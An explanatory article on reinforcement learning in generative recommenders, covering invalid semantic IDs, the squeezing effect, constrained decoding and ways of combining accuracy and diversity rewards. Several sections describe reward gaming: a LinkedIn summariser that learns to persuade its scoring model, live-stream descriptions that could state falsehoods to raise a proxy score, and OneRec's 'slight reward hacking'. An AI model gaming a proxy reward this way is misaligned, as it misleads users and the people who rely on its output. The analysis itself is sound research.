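A semantic-ID model picks one code at a time without checking that the finished combination belongs to an item. Suppose a catalogue contains (10, 21, 35) and (10, 23, 32) but not (10, 23, 35). If 35 often came after 10 in the training data, the model may still generate (10, 23, 35). The softmax function, which turns the model's raw scores (logits) into probabilities, gives every code a nonzero probability.

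The semantic IDs in the *OneRec Technical Report* leave a lot of room for a model to generate IDs that match no video. Three codes from codebooks of 8,192 entries allow about 550 billion IDs, so even five billion videos with an ID each would use less than 1% of them. Larger codebooks make the problem worse but improve the recommendations. Increasing the codebook size to 32,768 entries multiplied the number of possible IDs by 64 and raised the P-Score, a learned estimate of how well a video suits a user, from 0.2516 to 0.2635.

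Before reinforcement learning, OneRec generated mostly valid IDs, meaning IDs that matched a video. Afterwards, its validity rate fell below 50%. This happened despite two safeguards in the training recipe. Supervised training continued alongside reinforcement learning, and the algorithm limited the size of updates from poorly scored samples.

Invalid IDs can be much rarer on small public datasets. *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that its model generated 20 semantic IDs per user on three Amazon datasets, and that 99% to 100% of them matched real items. In *One Model, Two Markets* (2026), every ID generated for an advertisement was valid on four datasets, without constrained decoding. Thousands of IDs are easier to learn than billions, and a list of 20 includes fewer unlikely candidates than the 128 that the OneRec team checked for validity.

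### The squeezing effect

The OneRec team blames the drop on the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) described in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It follows from the way softmax works. If z(j) is the logit of code j, then

π(j) = exp(z(j)) / Σ exp(z(k))

and the log-probability of a sampled code y is

log π(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(k))

The slope of log π(y) is 1 − π(y) with respect to y's own logit and −π(j) with respect to any other logit. Zheng and colleagues show that GRPO and several related methods all produce updates with this pattern, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the method. If y scored below its group's average, training lowers log π(y). A step of size η changes the logits as follows:

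z(y) falls by η × (1 − π(y))

z(j) rises by η × π(j) for every other code j

The logit of every other code therefore rises in proportion to that code's current probability, and the logit of the most probable one rises most. Probabilities must add up to 1, so codes whose logits rise only a little can still become less probable.

The table shows one exaggerated step, with η = 2, for a model choosing among five codes. Codes A to D lead to real items and X does not.

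| Code | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 78.8% | 31.7% |
| B | 25% | 16.3% | 48.4% |
| C | 8% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| D | 5% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| X (invalid) | 2% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Penalising D raises A's probability by almost 19 percentage points, although D's probability was only 5% to begin with. Most of the rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which training did not penalise. Penalising A instead frees so much probability that all the other codes gain. Consistent with this, Ren and Sutherland found the effect most severe when training penalises an output that was already unlikely. For a simple classifier, they proved that the penalised output becomes less probable and the most probable of the others becomes more so. The remaining outputs usually, but not always, lose probability.

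This can make OneRec's output less valid, even though the favourite is usually a real video. OneRec needs hundreds of different candidates for each user, so it also has to include unlikely ones. In the example, the four most probable codes are all valid before D is penalised. Afterwards, X is more probable than D, so a search for the top four returns X, which is invalid.

This explanation also has a limit, because in this calculation a valid code drops below an invalid one only if training penalises it directly, as happened to D. C falls from 8% to 3.7%, but it goes from being 4 times as probable as X to 4.5 times. Training probably penalises valid codes often in OneRec, because many of the candidates that score below their group's average are real videos. In a full network, the codes also share weights, so an update can change their logits in ways that this calculation leaves out.

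The OneRec team illustrated the mechanism with a diagram but did not measure how the probabilities of valid and invalid codes changed. Ren and Sutherland studied language models trained with DPO, where the effect helps explain why long training can make even the preferred answer less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO also pushes down the probabilities of some outputs, and *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. The explanation for OneRec's measured fall in validity is therefore a plausible inference.

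### Rewarding valid IDs

The OneRec team added a format reward to repair the damage. For each user, the program selects a few of the generated IDs and gives each valid one an advantage of 1. It ignores invalid IDs because penalising them could cause more squeezing.

How the program selected IDs made a large difference. When it selected the five most probable of 128 candidates, all five were soon valid every time, but the share of valid IDs among all 128 rose and then fell. When it selected five candidates at random, that share climbed steadily to 95% and didn't decline.

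The first version is a small case of reward over-optimisation. Once the top five candidates were always valid, the reward was at its maximum, so fixing the other 123 could not raise it. A team that checked only those five would have found them all valid. With random selection, every candidate has a 5 in 128 chance of being checked, so the model can't consistently earn the full reward while part of the list is invalid.

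In live tests, the format reward raised the time users spent in the app by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%. These gains are small, but Kuaishou counts a 0.1% rise in app time as statistically significant. They probably came partly from having more usable candidates to choose from, since fewer IDs were invalid. In a separate offline comparison, generating 512 candidates instead of 64 raised the P-Score from 0.2051 to 0.3375. The format reward also makes randomly chosen valid videos more probable, which could have helped by counteracting the squeezing.

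*ZeroGR* (2026) notes that a reward can make invalid IDs rarer but cannot rule them out. At 95% validity, about six of every 128 candidates are still unusable.

### What constrained decoding leaves unsolved

Constrained decoding rules out invalid IDs. *LEGIT* (2026) explains that the decoder finds the permitted codes with a trie, a branching structure in which each path from the root spells out a real ID. The decoder then rescales the probabilities of those codes to add up to 1, a step that *Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations* (2026) sets out formally. A team could instead generate freely and delete invalid IDs at the end, but invalid partial IDs would then take up places in the beam search that real items could have had.

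*SIDScope* (2026) compared decoding with and without the constraint, using the same trained model on 500 test cases with 50 outputs each. Without the constraint, 988 of the 25,000 outputs were invalid, spread across 205 cases, and adding it eliminated them all. The right item was among the 50 outputs in 39 cases with the constraint and 35 without, but recall at 20 was 0.042 either way, so the improvement was confined to ranks below the top 20. This model's validity rate was already 96% without the constraint, so a model that produces invalid outputs as often as OneRec might gain more.

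Constrained decoding doesn't reverse training's effect on the valid items. In the earlier example, removing X after the update leaves D at 0.3%, down from 5%. The list is valid again, but A dominates it as much as before. The constraint doesn't make training stable either. Zheng and colleagues generated their training samples with constrained beam search, and GRPO's accuracy still broke down.

*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) notes that accuracy under a trie depends heavily on the first few tokens. If beam search drops the right item's first code, later steps can't recover that item, and the search ends at a different one. The trie ensures only that this other item is real.

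Real items can also be unsuitable, such as products that are out of stock or barred by a business rule. Some systems exclude these items by extending the constraint to individual requests, but according to *ZeroGR*, they still can't guarantee that every result complies. *LEGIT* deals with models that write a whole results page in one pass, where a fixed trie can't enforce some rules. For example, a trie of the catalogue doesn't record whether a product has already appeared higher on the page.

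The constraint also takes time to apply. Existing methods score every token in the vocabulary and then discard the forbidden tokens, and *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) argues that earlier research largely ignored the resulting delay. Kuaishou's recommenders handle more than 400,000 requests per second and must answer each within half a second. Besides preventing errors, a trie can improve recommendations. *Vectorizing the Trie* reports that restricting the output to new items greatly improved recommendations of products the model had never seen in training.

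### Invented films and weak endings

Models that recommend items by name can also invent them. In *Rank-GRPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read a Reddit conversation about films and reply with twenty titles and their release years. Supervised training on lists of catalogue films raised the share of recommended films found in the catalogue to above 99%. That share gradually fell during reinforcement learning, even though the recommendations became more accurate. For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, GRPO raised NDCG@20 on the test set from 0.0704 to 0.0945.

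Part of the problem is that GRPO applies a whole list's advantage to every token in it. The reward depends on how many films the user liked and how high they ranked, so a list that opens with one of those films may score above its group's average even if the fifteenth film is invented. Training then makes the invented title more likely, along with the one the user liked.

Rank-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each position by comparing the film there with the films in the same position in other lists. An invented film therefore gets no credit for a hit higher up the list, and the share of catalogue films fell noticeably more slowly under this method. Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to the lack of direct training on the catalogue at this stage. The reward may also contribute, because it gives zero both to invented films and to real films that the user didn't want.

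Zhu and colleagues also noticed that language models' lists get much worse towards the end. The table shows recall at 20 on the test set, with the contribution of the last five positions in brackets. The Rank-GRPO figures are for the version that credits each position only for its own film.

| Model | Supervised | GRPO | Rank-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1308 (0.0096) | 0.1803 (0.0186) | 0.2047 (0.0234) |
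| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1498 (0.0144) | 0.2037 (0.0231) | 0.2165 (0.0228) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1541 (0.0131) | 0.2186 (0.0240) | 0.2368 (0.0218) |

Reinforcement learning improved the end of the list for all three models. Zhu and colleagues argue that Rank-GRPO is especially good at this, but the bracketed figures support this only for the smallest model. For the two larger models, Rank-GRPO's advantage over GRPO came from higher positions. A second version of Rank-GRPO, which also credits a film for hits further down the list, did slightly better in the last five places, at 0.0252 and 0.0269. Both versions are within 0.003 of GRPO there for these two models, and the standard errors on the recall figures are 0.002 to 0.0035, so the differences could be chance.

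Less relevant films at the end of a list can be a sign of progress. During training with the version in the table, the films in fifteenth and twentieth place became more relevant and then less so, while the top positions kept improving. The model seems to have first learned to include good films and then to move them up the list.

### Summaries written for a scoring model

Some systems use reinforcement learning to write text that helps a ranking model and that users may never see. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise LinkedIn's data about a job seeker. The input averages 5,000 tokens and combines the person's profile, professional content, searches and past responses to job adverts. A larger, frozen language model then uses the summary and a new job advert to predict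 whether the person applied.

One reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Another also depended on the larger model's confidence. If the person had applied, it was

reward = log p(yes) − log p(no)

and if they hadn't, the sign was reversed. A third reward used NDCG to score how well the larger model ranked several jobs. All three rose on validation data during training.

The second reward keeps rising after the prediction is right. For someone who applied, increasing p(yes) from 0.6 to 0.99 raises this reward from 0.41 to 4.60, while the simple reward stays at 1. The limits on the second reward may also have encouraged overconfidence. Arora and colleagues clipped it to between −4 and 6 and trained on equal numbers of applications and non-applications. Summaries that always made the larger model certain of "yes" would earn 6 half the time and −4 the other half, an average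 of 1, whereas uninformative summaries that left the model undecided would earn 0.

Arora and colleagues report that this reward produced summaries that focused on the person's activities and included little from other sources. Their example, based on synthetic data, reads more like an attempt to persuade the scoring model than a description of the person. It states that a system administrator is highly relevant to any job in three fields and should be a top priority.

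They also had another language model, GPT-o1, judge the summaries, and human annotators checked its verdicts.

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage of sources | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Log-probability | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Ranking | 89% | 78.7% | 96% |

The losses of accuracy and conciseness were measured, but the evidence that the summaries neglected other sources comes from examples, because the coverage scores were nearly equal and the log-probability reward did slightly better than the ranking reward. The summaries could have mentioned most sources but given nearly all their space to activities, since the coverage score counts how many sources appear, not how fully each is covered.

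Without a limit, the summaries also grew so quickly that the researchers stopped the run early. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth but didn't stop it. A penalty of 0.00001 × (length − 150)² for summaries over 150 tokens kept them at about 150 tokens. The penalty is only 0.1 at 250 tokens but rises to 0.9 at 450, nearly as large as the reward for a correct prediction.

The model also added lists of jobs the person might like, which the input didn't always support. These lists always came in a new paragraph, so the researchers gave any output with more than one paragraph a reward of −1. They found this was enough to keep summaries grounded in the input. The rule doesn't check facts, though, so it would miss an unsupported claim in the first paragraph.

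Reinforcement learning didn't make all the text worse. The AUC of LinkedIn's own model for predicting engagement was 0.743 with hand-made text features and 0.769 with summaries from a model trained on the simple reward. Twenty LinkedIn employees rated the factual accuracy of summaries of themselves, and the average was 4.05 out of 5.

### Descriptions that fit the recommender

A description can help a recommender without being true. In *RecoReward*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe live streams on Kuaishou from video frames and transcribed speech. A frozen recommender measures how well each description matches two groups: users who recently engaged with the streamer, and other active users. The recommender score is

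score = average match with engaged users − λ × average match with other users

The second term works like the per-item centring that Li, Dong and colleagues applied to SASRec's scores, because it removes credit for descriptions that appeal to everyone. It also seemed to help here. The smaller of two models reached an HR@128 of 6.79% with λ = 0 and 8.42% with λ = 2, though each figure comes from a single training run.

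Mu and colleagues measured recommendation quality by training new recommenders on each model's descriptions and testing them on the next day's behaviour. For the larger, 9-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised HR@128 from 6.25% to 8.66%.

The results also include weak evidence of over-optimisation. When the researchers increased the number of descriptions sampled per stream from 12 to 16, HR@128 rose from 7.73% to 7.90%, but HR@64 fell from 4.61% to 4.56%. They suggest that larger groups contain more of the extreme descriptions that the proxy reward overrates. Each setting had only one training run, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

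The recommender score makes up 90% of the final reward. The other 10% depends on whether the output is valid JSON, a structured text format, with all the required fields. Mu and colleagues state that this check doesn't establish that the description is factually grounded. Their formal objective considers only descriptions that the stream supports, but the reward doesn't enforce this. A description that falsely says a shoe seller is offering a discount still passes the format check, and it earns a higher recommender score if bargain hunters tend to watch that seller.

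The evidence on accuracy comes from four streams, which the researchers chose to show differences in emphasis. They marked useful details in RecoReward's descriptions and errors in other models' descriptions, so the comparison could not reveal anything RecoReward made up. They acknowledge that stronger training could favour unsupported details, and that only an independent test of factual accuracy would show whether it does.

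## Experiments that add diversity and quality to the reward

Designers can try adding qualities that a reward leaves out, and several recommenders are now trained with rewards for variety or quality as well as accuracy. But reinforcement learning needs a single number for each output, so designers also have to combine the separate scores. Combining them poorly can make the model less accurate than before.

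The simplest way to combine several rewards is to add them. *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026) sums rewards for the final prediction, the reasoning behind it and the format. *RecThinker* (2026) gives an output a fixed score of −1 if it fails a check, and otherwise a weighted sum of rewards for accuracy and tool use. A team at the Chinese shopping app Taobao compared adding rewards with a stricter rule and found that adding them performed badly.

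### Four rewards for a list of tags

The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system of language models that helps choose products for Taobao's homepage. One model divides a user's interests into personas, such as a fashion persona and a health persona. For each persona, another model writes a list of tags, which are short product descriptions such as "Wool Blend Cardigan", and a conventional model finds products to match. After supervised training, the team trained the tag-writing model with GRPO, using four rewards:

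- Accuracy is the share of product categories the user went on to interact with that the tags cover.
- Alignment is the average score, between 0 and 1, that a reward model gives the tags for quality and for fit with the persona.
- Diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tags, using vectors from a text encoder.
- Length gives a tag 1 point for 6 to 11 words (counted in Chinese), 0.5 for 4, 5, 12 or 13 words, and 0 otherwise, averaged over the tags.

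The accuracy reward is a loose form of hit rate. The report on the system's successor describes it as the share of held-out items that the tags retrieve, but the formula counts categories, so a tag for one cardigan still scores if the user bought a different one. The diversity reward measures diversity within a list rather than across the catalogue.

When the team summed the four rewards, diversity dominated late in training and accuracy fell substantially. Diversity is much easier to raise than accuracy, because a model can make its tags less alike by naming unrelated items, such as a cardigan, a drill and a fish tank, without knowing anything about the user.

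The stricter rule, constrained reward shaping, works like a gate:

reward = accuracy, if alignment, diversity and length all reach their thresholds

reward = 0, otherwise

Under this rule, the accuracy and diversity rewards both kept improving throughout training. The model also made smaller updates and stayed closer to the supervised starting model. The table gives HR@30, which also counts categories rather than items.

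| Model | HR@30 |
|---|---|
| Previous system, RecGPT-V1 | 26.29% |
| Base language model | 23.08% |
| Supervised starting model | 29.20% |
| GRPO, summed rewards | 27.38% |
| GRPO, gated reward | 32.60% |

Reinforcement learning on the sum therefore undid part of what supervised training had achieved, while the gate added 3.4 percentage points. The report plots the diversity reward during training but gives no final diversity or alignment figures for either design, so it is less clear how much variety each produced. The gate beat the sum in this experiment, but the report doesn't state the weights it used in the sum, and different weights might have improved the sum's result.

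The only final figures for diversity and quality are for a different task, writing a short explanation for each recommended product. In that task, alignment was the main reward and diversity was the gate. Human annotators rated 40.73% of the new system's explanations as high quality, compared with 36.03% for RecGPT-V1, and diversity rose from 0.631 to 0.677. The gate may explain only part of these gains, because the new system also prompted the model differently and the team didn't test a summed reward on this task.

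The explanation task illustrates one advantage of a gate over a sum. Its diversity reward gives more points for words that are rare among the last 160 explanations, which a model could exploit by writing strange sentences. A gate limits this because additional rare words stop raising the reward once the explanation passes the threshold, whereas in a sum each rare word would keep adding to it.

### What a weighted sum cannot choose

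An example with three possible outputs shows how the rules differ. The gate requires a diversity of at least 0.5.

| Output | Accuracy | Diversity | Equal-weight sum | Sum weighted 0.8 and 0.2 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

The equal-weight sum ranks A and B in the same order as the gate does. But it ranks C above both, so training would keep giving up accuracy for unrequested variety. The accuracy-heavy sum prevents this but ranks A, the repetitive output, first.

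No other weights would put B first either, because B beats A only if the weight on accuracy is below 0.57 (with the two weights adding up to 1) and beats C only if it is above 0.75. A model that sometimes produced A and sometimes C could match B's average diversity with higher average accuracy, but every user would then get either a repetitive list or a less accurate one. The gate applies its minimum to each list separately.

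### Why a small weight may not help

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, reports that language models often concentrate on the easiest reward whatever weights the designers choose. One possible reason is that GRPO calculates advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If a group has four outputs with an accuracy of 0 and diversities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a diversity weight of 0.2 gives rewards of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. The advantages are then −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and they would be the same with a weight of 0.01.

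When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, the weight on a diversity bonus has no effect in groups where accuracy doesn't vary. With exact-match rewards, most groups contain no hit early in training, so the model would learn only from the diversity bonus in those groups, however small the bonus was. RecGPT-V2 is less exposed to this problem because categories are easier to hit than items and its version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

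Summing the rewards also hides differences between outputs. If a group has two outputs and one earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or two. GDPO, the NVIDIA team's method, normalises each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards, so a reward with a small weight still has a small effect. GDPO did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming.

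*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) later reported less favourable results for GDPO. With three rewards, GDPO's accuracy on new examples was 0.446, against 0.397 for GRPO, but with four rewards GRPO did as well or better. Normalising rewards separately may help, but it doesn't reliably resolve conflicts between them.

### Paying for variety only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues had more success with a gate that works in the opposite direction from Taobao's, which rewards accuracy only if the output is varied enough. With their gate, the model also earns the easier reward, for the extra property, only if its score on the harder one, accuracy, passes a threshold.

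*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind DynamicPO) also provides evidence for this order. It describes DIVER, a method for teaching language models mathematics. The model earned 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus for differing from the other answers in its group, either through unusual wording or through equations that no other answer contained.

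When the bonus went to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the model learned to write much longer answers, which earned larger bonuses, and its test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the answers from growing, but accuracy remained poor. Restricting the bonus to correct answers fixed both problems. The full method also capped the bonus and reduced its weight during training. It averaged 42.3% to 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, depending on the diversity measure, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO without the bonus.

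The failure is notable because the DIVER paper includes a theorem that the bonus can't change which policy is best. The theorem relies on a well-known method of adding temporary rewards that cancel out by the end of an episode. In DIVER they don't fully cancel. The paper's own derivation leaves a bonus for the diversity of the finished answer, so a model can still increase its reward by giving a different answer instead of a correct one.

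The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from Kuaishou, applies a similar idea to recommendation. The model writes a passage of reasoning about the user and then generates K items from it. Each item's reward is

reward = (1 if the item is one the user chose, otherwise 0) × (m − 1) / (K − 1)

where m is the number of different first codes among the K semantic IDs. The first code roughly corresponds to a category. With eight items, a hit earns 1 if all eight first codes differ, 0.57 if there are five different codes, and nothing if all eight items share one. A miss earns nothing however varied the list is, so the model can't make up for missing by being different.

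Removing the diversity factor from the reward lowered recall for live-stream recommendations when the model reasoned before answering, and the loss was greater for longer lists. This fits the theory that a second item of the same kind often adds little. But the team measured the benefit only as recall, so the experiment doesn't show how much more varied the factor made the lists.

The diversity factor also has less effect than it appears to, because GRPO's normalisation often cancels it. If all the hits in a group come from one passage of reasoning, they share the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it unless it is zero. The factor makes a difference only when passages with different amounts of variety both produce hits, or when a hit comes from a list with a single first code.

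The OneReason team still found that GRPO concentrated the model's output on a few items it was confident about. To widen recommendations, they supplemented the diversity term in the reward with a further round of supervised training on successful outputs from specialist models. Compared with reinforcement learning on all domains together, this sometimes lowered recall for the first item but generally raised it for longer lists.

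### Sums that worked

Adding rewards sometimes works. In *Aligning GPTRec with Beyond-Accuracy Goals with Reinforcement Learning*, Petrov and Macdonald (2024) first trained a recommender, GPTRec, to imitate BERT4Rec, a conventional recommender. They then trained it on a weighted sum of NDCG and either list diversity or a penalty for popular items. GPTRec generates its list one item at a time, so it can base each choice on the items already in the list.

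The alternative was to keep BERT4Rec unchanged and rerank its output, for example by repeatedly picking the item that best balanced relevance with difference from the items already picked. GPTRec offered a better trade-off in three of four experiments on films and games. In one case, its NDCG@10 was 8.8% higher than BERT4Rec's and its popularity bias was 8.6% lower. In another, on games, its lists were as diverse as the reranked ones and its NDCG@10 was 10% higher.

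These catalogues had only a few thousand items, and Petrov and Macdonald didn't test a gate. They also used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each result with a second network's prediction instead of a group of samples. A small weight may therefore have kept its small effect. Their popularity penalty is more directly relevant to catalogue diversity than the other diversity terms here, because it discourages the same bestsellers for every user. Kuaishou used a similar idea in OneRec by reducing the weight of viral videos.

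*F-GRPO* (Surana, Mundada and colleagues, 2026) applies separate rewards to two parts of a language model's output. The model first picks a set of items from 20 candidates and then ranks that set. A coverage reward measures how many of the relevant items are in the set, and a ranking reward measures how well the model ranked the set. "Coverage" here does not refer to how much of the catalogue users see.

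With a single summed reward, good ordering can offset a poor selection. If the selection has an advantage of −0.3 and the ordering +0.5, the sum is +0.2, so training reinforces both. F-GRPO instead applies −0.3 to the selection tokens and +0.5 to the ranking tokens. The table compares the two designs, with recall in percent.

| Model and data | Recall@1, summed | Recall@1, separate | Recall@5, summed | Recall@5, separate |
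|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, music | 44.7 | 46.8 | 73.9 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, films | 23.9 | 26.9 | 57.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, music | 38.7 | 40.0 | 71.3 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, films | 24.4 | 21.5 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

Separate rewards improved recall at five every time, but for the smaller model on films the sum gave a better first choice.

The choice of coverage reward made a larger difference than splitting it from the ranking reward. Surana and colleagues also tried F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of selected items that are relevant. If only one item is relevant, a set of ten that contains it scores 1 on recall but 0.18 on F1. With the F1 reward, the model learned to propose very few items. Using recall as the reward instead raised recall at five by 48% on music and 85% on films.

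### The price of a gate

Designers who use a threshold have to choose its value instead of the weights. In the example with three outputs, A is best if the diversity threshold is 0.2 or lower, B if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and C if it is higher. A threshold is easier to explain than a weight, but the right value still depends on the catalogue and on how the encoder measures similarity. The RecGPT-V2 team doesn't report its thresholds or how it chose them.

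Zheng and colleagues varied how many of a teacher model's top-ranked items received a reward, and found that the cut-off can be too strict or too loose. The strictest cut-off left too few rewarded items to learn from.

Taobao's gate can deprive training of a learning signal in the same way. If outputs clear each of three independent thresholds 80% of the time, about half pass all three. If they clear each only 30% of the time, fewer than 3% pass, and about 80% of groups of eight contain no passing output to learn from. An output that narrowly misses one threshold also gets zero, just like one that fails all three badly.

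RecGPT-V2 describes training as first satisfying the constraints and then improving accuracy, but the formula has no separate reward for satisfying them. A varied list with no hits earns zero, the same as a repetitive one, so the model can learn to be varied only from outputs that are also at least partly accurate. This kind of gate therefore needs a starting model that already passes it fairly often, which may be one reason it worked after supervised training.

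The quality of the scores used in the gate also matters. For tags, the alignment score only decides which outputs pass, but training its reward model to rank outputs against one another, rather than score each one separately, raised HR@30 from 31.24% to 32.60%.

A gate also gives no direct reward for exceeding the minimum. A list with an accuracy of 0.6 gets the same reward whether its diversity is 0.5 or 0.9. The reward still favours averaging somewhat above the threshold, because a model's outputs vary. If diversity varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.05, a model that averages exactly 0.5 fails half the time, while one that averages 0.6 fails about 2% of the time. Beyond that margin, more diversity adds no reward unless it also improves accuracy.

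### From hit rate to click score

The next version of Taobao's system kept the gate but replaced the hit-rate reward. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. Outputs in a group often had the same hit rate, which left the model nothing to learn from. The hit rate also didn't measure what happened after the model wrote its tags, when Taobao's ranking model selects which of the retrieved products people see.

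The system retrieves products that match the tags, and the ranking model predicts how likely the user is to click on each. The new reward is the average of the 100 highest predictions. The alignment, diversity and length thresholds still apply.

| Training | HR@30 | Average click score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, written reasoning | 35.08% | 0.0638 |
| Supervised, compressed reasoning | 34.62% | 0.0649 |
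| Compressed reasoning plus reinforcement learning | 36.93% | 0.0679 |

Reinforcement learning raised both measures. The rise in click score is weak evidence of better recommendations, because the click score is nearly the same quantity as the reward. The rise in HR@30 is stronger evidence, since the model no longer trained on hits. But the team didn't train a comparison model on the old hit-rate reward, so we can't tell whether the new reward raised HR@30 more than the old one would have.

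The change replaces one proxy with another, since a predicted click may not lead to a real one, and a real click may not mean the customer was satisfied. The first two rows of the table also show that the proxies can move in opposite directions, since compressing the reasoning lowered the hit rate but raised the click score. Matching the ranking model makes sense for a system whose suggestions must get past it, but the tag-writing model can then also learn the ranking model's mistakes. If the ranking model underrates a kind of product, tags for that product get a low reward, even for users who would have bought it.

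The click score resembles the collaborative rewards that caused exposure collapse in Li, Dong and colleagues' experiments, and it lacks their correction for items that score well with everyone. Averaging over the top 100 products offers some protection, because a single bestseller has only a hundredth of the weight. But it also favours tags that retrieve many products, since extra candidates can raise the average of the top 100 but never lower it. The alignment threshold should block the vaguest tags, because Taobao's quality criteria require tags to be specific.

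The diversity threshold doesn't protect against exposure collapse, because it applies to each list separately. In a separate analysis, the tags for two randomly chosen users had an average category overlap of 11.36%, so the system doesn't give everyone the same list. The team didn't report the overlap before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether training on the click score narrowed the range of tags across users.

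## What live tests and audits show

In a live test, or A/B test, a company gives a new model to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users still on the old one. Kuaishou has published several live tests of OneRec, its generative recommender, and the Japanese marketplace Mercari has published two that went badly. Outside researchers rarely have that kind of access, so many study ranking by recording what appears in volunteers' feeds.

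### Fewer videos, watched for longer

The *OneRec Technical Report* measures what reinforcement learning adds, starting with training on one narrow proxy reward, the view-through rate. This is the probability that a user will watch a given video, as predicted by one of Kuaishou's existing ranking models. The table shows live results with and without this training, as percentage changes from the company's older system, for different numbers of candidate videos generated per request.

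| Candidates | Reinforcement learning | Predicted view-through | Watch time | App stay time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | 0.1978 | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | Yes | 0.2138 | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | No | 0.2239 | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | Yes | 0.2387 | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | No | 0.2444 | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | 0.2494 | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

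With 32 candidates, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the gain in watch time and more than doubled the drop in videos viewed. Compared with the old system, average watch time per video works out about 6% higher without reinforcement learning and 14% higher with it. People may have found more videos worth finishing, or the model may have learned to pick longer ones. The OneRec team warns that longer viewing doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations, but it chose its training settings by watch time and app stay time and used the number of videos viewed only for reference.

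Most of the fall in videos viewed was not caused by reinforcement learning. Without it, the fall grew from 4.18% to 15.54% when the number of candidates rose from 32 to 512. If OneRec shows the candidates with the highest predicted view-through, generating more candidates also optimises the reward, so a team can over-optimise a proxy without training on it. Best-of-n sampling optimised the reward in the same way in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments.

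With 512 candidates, the pattern reversed. Reinforcement learning still raised the predicted view-through rate, but watch time fell and the number of videos viewed partly recovered. Over-optimisation would produce this combination of rising reward and falling watch time. But the evidence is weak, because the team gives no margin of error for watch time, and app stay time rose slightly, by less than the 0.1% that Kuaishou counts as significant.

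### A higher score with little live gain

The training videos can come from the fixed pre-trained model or from the current model. The second option is called on-policy training. In OneRec's tests, it raised the predicted view-through rate by 5.61%, but watch time by only 0.79% and app stay time by 0.04%. The team blames this on a poorly defined reward, which led to "slight reward hacking".

In contrast, collecting the training samples by beam search instead of random sampling raised predicted view-through by only 1.45%, but app stay time by 0.60%. The size of a gain in this reward is therefore a poor guide to the size of the live gain. The result also agrees with the offline experiments in which beam search trained better recommenders.

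Reward hacking is a plausible diagnosis, but the test doesn't establish it. The reward is a prediction, so it can rise because people watch more of the recommended videos or because the model recommends videos that the ranking model overrates. The prediction might also be accurate, but the extra viewing might not keep people in the app. Comparing predicted with actual view-through for the same users would help distinguish these cases, but the team reports only the prediction.

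### A reward built from many behaviours

The team then replaced view-through with the P-Score, a single score for each user and video. Separate parts of a neural network predict behaviours such as clicks, long views and likes, and a final part combines what they have learned into the score. Designers still decide how much each behaviour counts during training. Compared with OneRec without this reward, the P-Score raised watch time by 0.21%, app stay time by 0.26% and videos viewed by 0.17% in Kuaishou's main app. In Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, the gains were 0.71%, 0.22% and 0.35%.

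The broader reward seems to have removed the narrow reward's side effect, but the number of candidates may explain part of the improvement. OneRec generates 512 candidates in production, and with that many, even the view-through reward raised the number of videos viewed by 1.97% compared with no reinforcement learning.

Kuaishou's main comparison of OneRec with its older system ran for a week on 5% of traffic. OneRec alone matched the old system's app stay time, but likes fell by 2.0% in the main app and 2.6% in Lite, and follows and comments also fell. When the P-Score model also chose which of the generated videos to show, every measure was higher than with the old system. App stay time rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in Lite, and likes rose by 2.43% and 1.49%. More selection by a proxy clearly helped in this case, but likes are not an independent check because the P-Score is trained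 to predict them.

The team also found a problem that doesn't show up in any of these measures. Without a filter after the model, OneRec showed many more videos from viral content farms, accounts that mostly repackage and clip existing material. The team caught the collapse in OneRec's validity rate by counting invalid IDs, which a program can do, but someone has to decide that content farms are a problem before anyone can measure them.

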